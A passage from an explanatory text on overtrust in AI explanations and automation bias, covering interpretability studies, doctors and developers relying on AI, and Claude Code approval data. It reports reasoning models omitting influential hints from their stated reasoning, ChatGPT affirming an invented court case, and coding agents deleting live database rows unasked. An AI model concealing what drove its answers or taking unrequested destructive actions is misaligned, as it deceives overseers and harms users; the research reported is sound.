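The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which rescale and shift the result. For the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and variance are both 5, so the normalized values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalization in 2015 and showed that it let an image classifier reach the same accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. They said it speeds up training by reducing what they called "internal covariate shift." As training changes the early layers, the numbers that reach the later layers keep shifting, and the later layers must keep readjusting.

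This sounds right, and other researchers repeated it as established fact. Lipton and Steinhardt objected that the paper never defined the shift precisely enough to tell whether the claim was true. A distribution can change in its mean, spread or shape, and the paper did not specify how to measure the change.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues tested the idea that batch normalization helps training by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They trained a network with batch normalization but added random noise right after each normalization step. The noise's mean and spread changed at every training step, which made the layers' inputs unstable again. If stability explained the benefit, the noise should have removed it. Instead, the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization and better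 than one with none, even though its layers' inputs were less stable than in the network with none. Santurkar's team also measured instability by how much a layer's required adjustment changed when the layers before it were updated. Batch normalization did not reliably reduce this change.

Only Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation failed; batch normalization still worked, and their measurements of how well it worked still held. Santurkar's team proposed instead that batch normalization makes the training problem smoother, so that a small change to the network has a more predictable effect on its error and training can safely take larger steps. They supported this with measurements and some mathematical proofs. But showing that training becomes both smoother and faster does not prove that the smoothness causes the speed. To prove that, a researcher would have to change the smoothness while holding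 everything else fixed, which is hard to do.

### Convincing accounts of untrained networks

With batch normalization, people were explaining a training technique. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained network has learned. An unusually simple way to check their work is to run the same method on a network that has learned nothing.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Thomas Heap and colleagues, 2025) applies sparse autoencoders to language models whose weights are random. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller system that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Another language model then reads the passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "words about cooking". The description scores well if it can be used to predict which new passages will activate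 the feature.

Heap and colleagues applied this method to ordinary language models and to copies whose internal numbers were random. The descriptions scored about as well in both cases. This can happen because text has plenty of structure of its own, and a random network passes some of it along. A network that has never learned anything about ovens can still have a feature that is active whenever the word "oven" appears. The description of when the feature is active is then correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned a concept.

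*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, argues that the problem is widespread and several other popular methods can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity.

The methods can still be useful despite these results, because a feature might appear only in the trained network or do much more there. But a high score for the trained network means little until someone has also scored an untrained copy, just as the 30 per cent figure meant little without the ordinary cancellation rate.

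### When a language model supplies the story

The staff at the e-commerce company and the inventors of batch normalization had to think of their own stories, but a language model can now write one on request, even about its own answers. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that such text is not an explanation in the sense that a SHAP chart is. When a user asks why a model gave an answer, the model runs again and generates a likely continuation of the conversation. The second run has no record of the calculations behind the first, so it cannot report them.

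Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who submitted a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that legal databases contained it. This reply could not verify the case because it came from the same source as the error.

Sarkar's argument is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Every word a model generates becomes part of the input for the next one, so the written reasoning can affect the answer. The reasoning can still leave out what influenced the answer most, and researchers can measure how often it does.

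In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, the hint had very probably caused the switch. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

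As in the stocking study, the choices revealed an influence that the stated reasons mostly left out. The percentages apply to two models from early 2025 and to hints that are easy to use without writing out any reasoning. A model may have to write down more of what it relies on when a problem is too hard to solve without doing so.

Inventing a reason for the 1 January customers takes a little imagination, and an analyst who cannot think of one may check the data. A language model can supply several plausible reasons in seconds, so she may never get stuck and check.

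### What a test would have looked like

Guessing at causes is normal in science and necessary for data analysis. An odd result may have dozens of possible causes, and it makes sense to start with the most plausible. Ioffe and Szegedy published their guess, which gave Santurkar's team something to test. Lipton and Steinhardt also accept speculation, as long as authors label it. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, another training technique, for confining a loose comparison with sexual reproduction to a section marked as motivation.

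Guessing at an explanation can also keep people from changing good data. If the managers at the e-commerce company had not thought of debts and bankruptcies, the data scientist might have treated 50,000 genuine records as errors and changed them.

People go wrong when they treat the guess as settled. In most of the cases above, they could have tested it in less time than it took to hold the meeting or write the paper in which it appeared.

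| Story | Test | Result that would count against the story |
|---|---|---|
| An expected input ranks low because the business already acts on it | Train the model on data from before the business did so | The input ranked just as low then |
| High earners apply for these loans because of past debts | Compare their credit scores with other applicants' (the company had rough scores for about 100,000 people) | The high earners' scores are normal |
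| The edges of an X-ray stand out because the patient moved | Cover the edges and run the model again on many images | Predictions change even for patients who kept still |
| Widowed people have higher incomes because they inherit | Check whether the income column includes inheritances | It does not |

The last column matters as much as the middle one. The data scientist who compared average ages after seeing the SHAP chart did run a test, but its result would have been almost the same with or without the fault. The project manager's explanation about the missing input has a similar weakness unless someone specifies which inputs should have fallen, and when, before checking.

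## Does expertise protect against automation bias?

The managers who stopped a data scientist from "correcting" 50,000 loan records knew more than he did about borrowers but less about models, so either side could have claimed to be the experts. At least three kinds of knowledge can help someone catch a machine's mistake, and each would have helped differently with the spike at age 38 in the census model.

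| Expertise | What the person knows | What the person could conclude about the spike |
|---|---|---|
| In the task | How pay varies with age | Incomes do not jump at 38 and fall back at 39 |
| In AI | How people prepare data and train models | Somebody may have filled gaps with the average age |
| In the tool | What the height of the curve measures | The curve describes the model, which may have learned something false |

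People often have one kind of knowledge without the others. Most respondents to the 2020 survey of practitioners worked with machine learning but could not say what the charts' scores meant. Respondents with more years of experience were only slightly less confident in the explanations. Years of experience combine all three kinds of knowledge, which other studies come closer to separating.

### Doctors looking at skin

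Experience with the task gave radiologists only partial protection against wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, report much stronger protection from expertise. In their study, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and gave up to three possible diagnoses for each. They also saw an AI's prediction, which was right about 79 per cent of the time. In a separate, easier task, 623 laypeople judged whether a mole was a melanoma or harmless, with help from an AI that was right on 10 of 12 images. Wrong predictions lowered the laypeople's accuracy by 15 to 21 points, depending on the type of explanation shown, and accuracy fell most when the explanation was a paragraph written by a language model. The physicians' accuracy barely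 changed when the AI was wrong.

The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 and is probably the one DHInsights described. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu as explaining that experts can compare an AI's reasons with what they already know. Someone with less experience may treat those reasons as part of the evidence.

That is a sensible account, but the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, so the average number of correct answers that those predictions could overturn was

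$$2.5 \times 0.115 \approx 0.29$$

per physician. Someone who abandoned their own wrong diagnosis for the AI's equally wrong one would be showing automation bias, but their accuracy would stay the same.

To compare levels of expertise on the same task, Xu and colleagues also tested 320 medical students. They counted people as "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the AI was correct. More students than physicians were deferential by this definition, by about 7 percentage points after statistical adjustment. But a person can meet the definition while ignoring the AI. Someone who did so, with an 11.5 per cent chance of being right on each image, would be wrong on all 2.5 images the AI got wrong about 74 per cent of the time ($0.885^{2.5} \approx 0.74$). Students who knew less about skin would look more deferential for the same reason.

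Zewe also reports, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that the most deferential people were the worst at the task without AI. This result is hard to interpret too, because part of the link comes from how the researchers counted deference.

The physicians' protection may also depend on whether they make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. When the AI's prediction and a written explanation came first, the share of deferential physicians rose by 19 percentage points. However, the researchers had divided the physicians among eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so the rise amounts to three or four people.

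### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which wrong advice did harm despite the participants' knowledge of medicine. The 44 physicians had also completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

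Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, along with conventional medical resources. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Three other physicians scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps without knowing which group they were marking.

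Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, compared with 73.3 per cent for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That figure averages over all six cases, though only three contained errors. If the advice made no difference on the sound cases, the loss on the flawed ones was

$$14.0 \times \frac{6}{3} = 28 \text{ points}$$

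According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger than the average across all participants.

Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so we can't tell whether the training helped. Both groups also had ChatGPT, although KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a notice for a talk about this research, describes the comparison group as unassisted. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice.

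The notice also mentions an earlier trial in which AI-literacy training raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. The two results are compatible, because a course can teach doctors to get more out of a language model without making them good at spotting its errors. A doctor who has found the model useful also has a reason to consult it again.

### A little knowledge of AI

Among the general public, people who know more about AI do not always rely on it less. In a preregistered survey experiment, 9,000 people in nine countries responded to national-security scenarios. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability.

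Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people of every skill level overestimated how well they had done with ChatGPT, and that AI-literate users did so more than novices. Overestimating one's performance is different from following wrong advice, but people who are sure they did well have little reason to check their work.

### Students and a robot that recited numbers

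AI training can also change what people take to be an explanation. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants imagined they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food.

The three robots moved identically and differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in ordinary English, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced each action, with statements such as "I will stand still." The third displayed five unlabelled numbers, like 1.32998974 and 2.07117343.

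The numbers were Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from each possible action. The program behind all three robots calculated a Q-value for every action and took the action with the highest. A viewer who worked this out could tell which action the program rated highest and by how much, but not why one action had a higher value than another.

Overall, both groups preferred the robot that gave reasons, but they disagreed about the other two. The students' odds of giving the numerical robot a higher rank were about 2.15 times those of the online workers. The students found the numerical robot harder to understand than the robot that announced its actions, yet they ranked it as more intelligent. Nothing in the robots' behaviour justified that ranking, because they all behaved identically.

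The students' comments suggest a reason. They had recently studied this kind of program and taken exams on it, and they knew that engineers fix software by looking at its internal numbers. So many thought that if the robot failed, the numbers would help them find out why. One student wrote that the numerical robot would be the most useful to debug "if I were to understand what that numbers mean". Only a small minority worked out that the robot chose the highest number, and even fewer guessed what the numbers stood for.

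Some online workers also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence, because they could not follow them and assumed that something so hard to follow must be clever, whereas the students trusted the numbers because they expected to be able to use them.

Ehsan and colleagues call this faith in numbers unwarranted. It was unwarranted as a judgement of intelligence, but it is easier to defend as a hunch about debugging, because a log of Q-values would help an engineer more than a robot saying "I will move right". The students' mistake was to think they had made a diagnosis when they had not and, from these numbers alone, often could not.

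The experiment measured attitudes. Participants did not have to act on what a robot said, and they had no better evidence that they could have ignored. The researchers also could not randomly assign people to study AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though they were similar in age and education. Still, Ehsan and colleagues suggest that the same habit may help explain why data scientists over-trust SHAP, which also presents its explanations as numbers.

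### Novices and experts with the same SHAP charts

Naqvi and colleagues watched 12 experts and 11 novices use SHAP to explore a model that predicted which passengers survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Participants worked in a notebook, thought aloud, and could write their own code. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions, with the charts still available.

The novices moved quickly from the data to the charts and treated the charts as ground truth. They studied the colours and axes closely and returned to the same plots several times, but seldom checked a pattern by another method. One explained that richer passengers survived because they were probably in more secure parts of the ship with more lifeboats. Another recalled a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, when in fact women survived far more often, and was satisfied that a single prediction agreed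 with it. Counting the survivors by sex would have revealed the mistake, but the novice checked one SHAP chart against another instead.

The experts started from the purpose of the data and formed hypotheses before they looked at any charts. They wanted to know how the software calculated SHAP values, and when they couldn't find out, many ignored the charts and wrote their own code. One said he would rather just plot the distribution of ages.

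This looks like good protection against automation bias, but the experts also made mistakes. When a chart showed a pattern that seemed to come from a few unusual records, several of them blamed SHAP, although the chart accurately showed a problem in the data or the model. Only two of the 12 recognized this and saw that the charts could help them find such problems.

Many experts also stopped consulting the charts once they felt they understood enough, and relied on intuition from their first impressions. They were more sceptical of the software than of their own judgement. The novices were more open to surprises and noticed some unusual cases that the experts missed.

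#### Why the novices' higher score settles little

The novices answered 80.9 per cent of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2 per cent. The gap of 6.7 points is about two-thirds of one question, and scores varied widely within both groups, with standard deviations of 16.4 and 17.3 points. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample to another, is

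$$\sqrt{\frac{16.4^2}{11} + \frac{17.3^2}{12}} \approx 7.0 \text{ points}$$

The uncertainty is therefore as large as the gap. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from the experts being about 8 points better to the novices being about 21 points better. A study would need roughly 100 people in each group to reliably detect a true gap of this size.

The questions also favoured the novices' approach. Many were about what a SHAP chart showed, so people who had studied the charts closely had an advantage. A question about whether the model could be trusted might have favoured the experts. Naqvi and colleagues attributed the result more to different ways of working than to ability.

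It is also unclear who counted as an expert. The researchers set the dividing line at 67 per cent on a test of AI knowledge, then moved people whose interviews suggested a different level of expertise. Seven of the 11 novices had scored above the line, and one had matched the best expert's score of 93.55 per cent. One expert had scored 45 per cent. The interviews may well have been a better guide than the test, but using them makes the groups depend heavily on the interviewers' judgement. The experts were also not veterans, since the oldest was 30 and half had less than a year and a half of job experience.

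### Volunteers who only looked like experts

The researchers had good reason to distrust the test, because most of the high scorers they first found on public forums turned out to be less knowledgeable volunteers using generative AI. A questionnaire about AI skills didn't help, because nearly everyone rated themselves highly.

Naqvi and colleagues then recruited through university newsletters, professional groups and people they trusted, and asked participants to keep their cameras on. Of 290 new respondents, 108 qualified and 23 took part.

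Ten years ago, a hard multiple-choice test could keep most impostors out of an online study. Now it may only show that a volunteer has a chatbot. This is a particular problem for research on expertise, because impostors make experts look more like novices. Suppose that real experts follow 20 per cent of wrong advice and novices follow 60 per cent. If half of a study's "experts" are novices with a chatbot, the measured rate for experts will be

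$$0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 60 = 40 \text{ per cent}$$

Half of the true difference has disappeared. If impostors also use a chatbot for the main task, the researcher is partly measuring how the chatbot reads a SHAP chart.

Large online samples may include people who don't belong in the study. Interviewing participants makes cheating harder, but it takes time, so samples stay small and may be too small to answer the question. Recruiting through trusted contacts also tends to bring in similar people. All 23 participants in this study were between 21 and 30, and most had a graduate degree.

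### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggested in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance, that people's certainty about a technology depends on their relationship to the people who produce knowledge about it.

Those who design and test a technology tend to have doubts, because they know how much judgement goes into the results. A guidance engineer, for example, knows how many assumptions it takes to estimate a missile's accuracy from a few test flights. People who are committed to the technology but did not produce the results are the most certain, since they see only the final figure. Those who reject the technology, or support a rival to it, are the least certain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the makers, the line dips for the committed users, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

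A data scientist who inspects her own model with SHAP belongs in two places on this graph. She knows about the model's messy data and arbitrary settings because she made it, so she should have doubts about it. She may be much surer of the SHAP chart, since she did not make SHAP. If the chart looks reasonable, her confidence in it can settle her doubts about the model.

Some of the evidence fits MacKenzie's account. The participant in the 2020 study who trusted SHAP's designers without fully understanding the values it produced was in the position of MacKenzie's users. The makers of the GAM package who worked on that study were more cautious, and reported in detail how badly people read the package's charts. The survey on national security found a similar pattern, with over-reliance among people who knew a little about AI. However, the survey measured knowledge, while MacKenzie was concerned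 with people's position and commitments. These can differ, because a user can know a lot about a technology without knowing what its makers worry about.

The experts in the *Titanic* study fit the theory less well. They used SHAP but had not made it, which should have put them in the trough with the novices, yet they doubted it. They could be classed as outsiders instead, because they were committed to rival methods such as their own code and plots. But the theory will fit any result if researchers can choose people's positions after hearing their opinions.

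A fairer test would sort people in advance into those who write explanation software, those who use it every day and those who prefer other methods. All three groups would look at charts of models whose workings the researchers already knew, and bet on whether each chart described its model correctly. If the theory is right, the daily users would bet the most. The results would also show whether their confidence was justified, as it may sometimes be.

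## Do practitioners check the code and papers that AI writes for them?

Developers who let an AI write their code don't know its weak spots as well as they would if they had written it themselves. In one large survey, nearly all developers said they did not fully trust AI-written code, but only about half said they always checked it. When Anthropic had more than a thousand paid testers use its coding agent, only about one in seven stopped a dangerous command. However, developers at one software company doubled their output with AI without having to undo a larger share of their changes.

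Researchers can learn what people say about their habits from surveys and what they click from usage logs. To find automation bias, researchers also need to know whether the AI was wrong and whether the person could have noticed the error.

### What developers say in surveys

Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and published the results in January 2026. Of these, 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). The two groups must overlap. If 96 per cent lack full trust and 52 per cent do not always check, the share who do both is at least

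$$96 + 52 - 100 = 48 \text{ per cent}$$

So about half of the developers sometimes committed code that they did not fully trust and had not checked. The wording of the questions may make the gap between distrust and checking look larger than it is, because a careful developer could honestly answer both "not fully" and "not always". Such a developer might expect one mistake in a thousand lines and check everything except a change to the colour of a button.

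@IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), a Japanese news report on the survey, adds that 95 per cent of the developers spend time reviewing or fixing AI code. Many use AI for prototypes, where a mistake does little harm, but 58 per cent use it for critical services.

According to the headline of ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'*, nearly half of developers don't check AI code, and 38 per cent give the extra time as their reason. This goes further than the data, in which 38 per cent said that AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's code, not that they skip the review. Okuneva, in *The AI trust gap*, does suggest that the effort explains the missing checks. Okuneva works in product marketing at Sonar, and the article names Sonar's product as a tool that can help.

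Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, got 14,304 replies to its *Developer Survey 2026*. The survey asked a more useful question, because its answers specify when people trust AI.

| "How much do you trust the output from AI tools?" | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
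| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Few developers report the unconditional trust that would worry a safety engineer. But "when I can easily verify it" does not mean "after I have verified it". A developer may relax because a check would be easy, and then not do it. (The 48 per cent here and the 48 per cent in Sonar's survey are answers to different questions, and match by coincidence.)

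Stack Overflow's trust figures for 2025 (31 per cent) and 2026 (87 per cent) are not comparable, although Stack Overflow presents them as a large rise in trust. In its *Developer Survey 2025*, people rated their trust in the accuracy of AI tools, and more of them distrusted it (46 per cent) than trusted it (33 per cent). Someone who distrusts AI's accuracy in general can still trust output that is easy to test, so their answers could differ between the two years even if their opinion had not changed. Our World in Data also points out that the respondents are not a random sample of developers, because people who use the site often are more likely to see the survey.

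Even a developer who reviews AI code may not understand it. In a survey of 377 engineers and team leaders in the United States and Europe by the publication LeadDev, reported by Inc. Russia, 82 per cent said that people still review most or all of the AI code at their companies. But 58 per cent said they grasp only the general intent of the code, and 11 per cent said they mainly check that it runs and passes automated tests. Many people who say in surveys that they check AI code may mean a similarly limited review.

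In another survey, by the software-testing company TestMu AI, 81 per cent of teams said they had merged AI code they did not fully understand, according to TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*. A team could say yes after doing this only once. The figure would be more informative if compared with the share of teams that have merged a colleague's code without fully understanding it, which is unlikely to be small.

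### Why approving 97 per cent of requests does not prove bias

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files, edits code and runs commands on a developer's computer. In its manual mode, long the default, it asks permission before running a command or changing a file. The records of these requests show what people did, rather than what they say they did in a survey.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93 per cent and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but infers from the high approval rate that many users approve them by reflex.

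That may be true, but it does not follow from the approval rate. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful. A careful user refuses all 5, along with 25 harmless ones that she would rather handle differently. A careless user refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97 per cent, but the careless user will on average stop only

$$5 \times \frac{30}{1{,}000} = 0.15$$

of the harmful requests. The approval rate cannot tell these two people apart. Only the refusal rate among harmful requests can, and it requires somebody to work out which requests were harmful. Anthropic studied the agent's actions in a separate analysis from February 2026, and found that most were low-risk and reversible, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

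Users are also much more likely to reject the agent's plans, turning down 39 per cent of them. A plan is usually easier to read than a command, and a mistake in it can waste an hour's work, so it makes sense to check plans more closely. People sometimes reject a plan because they want something else, not because they have found a fault, but a rejection rate this high still shows that they are not simply agreeing with whatever the agent proposes.

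The 97 per cent figure, however, excludes actions that users have told the agent to stop asking about. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Much of the agent's work therefore goes ahead without users approving each action.

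#### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

The February analysis also compared new and experienced users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one instruction.)

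Experienced users interrupt more often than new users, which suggests that they have moved from inspecting each step to watching for trouble, rather than only becoming complacent. The rise is partly due to how each group can stop a bad command. A new user can refuse permission, while someone who has turned off permission requests has to interrupt. The higher figure therefore shows that experienced users are still watching some of the time, but not that they catch more mistakes.

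Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. People rated as experts in the task delegated more. One instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in success, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for everyone rated intermediate or higher.

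The people who handed over the most work were also the ones who knew most about it, which is a good reason not to treat delegation as a symptom of automation bias. However, an AI model rated expertise by reading each session, based in part on what users asked the agent to verify, so the "experts" were by definition partly people who checked. The measure of success could also miss hidden faults, because a session counted as a success if the code passed the tests and the user was happy.

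Counting how often developers accept an AI's code suggestions can overstate their overreliance on it, because accepting a suggestion can be a way of trying it out. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research by Sabouri and colleagues in which developers readily accepted suggestions at first but eventually kept only 52 per cent of them.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic also ran an experiment that, unlike the approval rate, measured how people responded to a request known to be harmful. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

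Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made that check the default in place of most human approvals.

The testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands. Unlike the 97 per cent, this figure covers only harmful requests, so it can be compared with the 65 per cent of wrong instructions that students followed in Skitka's simulator. The testers also had the contrary evidence in front of them, in the text of the request.

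The testers paid some attention. Users in general refuse 3 per cent of requests, so if the testers were similar, they refused the dangerous command four or five times as often as an ordinary one. But this difference almost disappeared in long sessions. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue would explain this, but another possible explanation is that people who click quickly without reading reach their fiftieth request sooner.

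The experiment probably exaggerates how careless developers are with their own work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and might reasonably not have cared about a command to delete files in a practice environment. Testers who could not read the command had no evidence to neglect, and we cannot tell from the share who refused how many testers this applies to. Anthropic also published the result to justify a product change that it associates with higher output among business customers. Even with these caveats, 13.6 per cent is not reassuring, though a developer with a live customer database might do better.

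Records suggest that harmful actions get past people in real work too. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4 per cent with the automated check. Because these sessions were already suspicious, the percentages don't measure how common such accidents are in ordinary use. They also don't show whether the user read the request, misjudged it or never looked at it.

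### Faults in the code itself

Faulty generated code is harder to reject than a dangerous command, which is usually one line that a person can refuse in a second. The developer first has to find the fault, which can be anywhere in hundreds of lines that otherwise work.

Perry and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on this with security-related programming tasks. As *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) summarizes it, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. Assistants of that time made many mistakes. In an even earlier test by Pearce and colleagues, about 40 per cent of 1,689 programs that GitHub Copilot wrote had a vulnerability, though the scenarios were chosen because they invite security mistakes. Current models write much better code, so the size of the 2023 effect no longer applies,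 but it is still worth testing whether people with an AI assistant write worse code and are more confident in it.

*From Preventive to Reactive*, a 2026 study, found a similar lack of checking in 14 observed coding sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant. In two sessions, the developer caught a security problem that the instructions had not mentioned. In the other 12, the developers either did not review the code for security or said they were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

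One of the two developers who succeeded noticed, immediately and without a hint, that the AI's code for updating a user's profile was unsafe. The code took the user's identity from the data the user submitted instead of the secure record of who had logged in, so anyone could change someone else's profile by submitting that person's ID. The other developer asked the AI whether there were any more security concerns, and its answer included a type of attack that the developer said they "didn't think of".

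Asking the AI again worked here because the developer asked it to look for new problems, which a person can check, whereas the New York lawyer asked an AI to confirm its own answer. But if the AI had given no new warnings, a developer might have taken that as proof that the code was safe, which would be an omission error.

The study had no group that worked without AI. Some of the 12 might have missed the same faults in a colleague's code, or written them themselves. Such comparison groups are also becoming harder to arrange. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), a controlled study of freelance developers, the researchers told the comparison group not to use AI assistants but could not ensure that everyone complied. If some did use AI, the measured difference between the two groups would be too small.

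Using AI may also weaken the skills people need to check its work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse afterwards at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average were not significantly faster. Such developers may later miss a fault because they cannot recognize it. This problem is different from automation bias, and reminding developers to look more carefully would not solve it.

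#### When an AI reviews the code first

Many companies now have an AI review new code before a person does. This could help people find more faults, or it could make them miss whatever the AI missed, as the spell checker did to strong writers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code using AI-written reviews. The AI's comments redirected their attention, and they found more of the minor problems but not more of the serious ones. They did not save time or become more confident.

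So the developers did look where the AI pointed. The study found no increase in the number of serious faults they caught, but it found no decrease either, so this is not a case of overreliance causing harm. When a good review points to the wrong places, the reviewer may only miss a chance to catch more faults.

### Twice the output and no more reversals

If developers were approving bad code, their companies should eventually notice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

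The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then, about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as AI-authored.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated reviewer examined | 19% | 84% |

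These shares hide two large changes in absolute numbers. The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the number that received a written comment from a person actually rose, by a factor of roughly

$$3.1 \times \frac{21}{39} \approx 1.7$$

The number that no person reviewed rose much faster, from 11 per cent of the old total to 32 per cent of the new one:

$$3.1 \times \frac{32}{11} \approx 9$$

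The reviewers did more careful reviewing in total than before, but could not keep up. There were only half again as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without a comment. An approval without a comment might mean that the reviewer read every line and found nothing wrong, or that she did not read the code at all.

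Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and company-wide it fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon after making them. In the one or two weeks after such a change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a new feature.

This is the best evidence that developers can check AI code less without obvious harm. The automated reviewer may have caught the problems that people no longer looked for, and some of the earlier reviews may have been unnecessary.

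It is weaker evidence that the code was sound. Somebody has to notice a fault before reversing a change, so a company that checks less carefully could also reverse less. Rapid growth can also hide faults. Suppose that 2 per cent of changes are bad and that people take three months to discover them. A company that merges 1,000 changes in January and 2,000 in April will reverse 20 in April, which is only 1 per cent of that month's changes. The distortion is small if people find most faults within days. He and colleagues warn of this dilution, and add that their measures miss unrepaired defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

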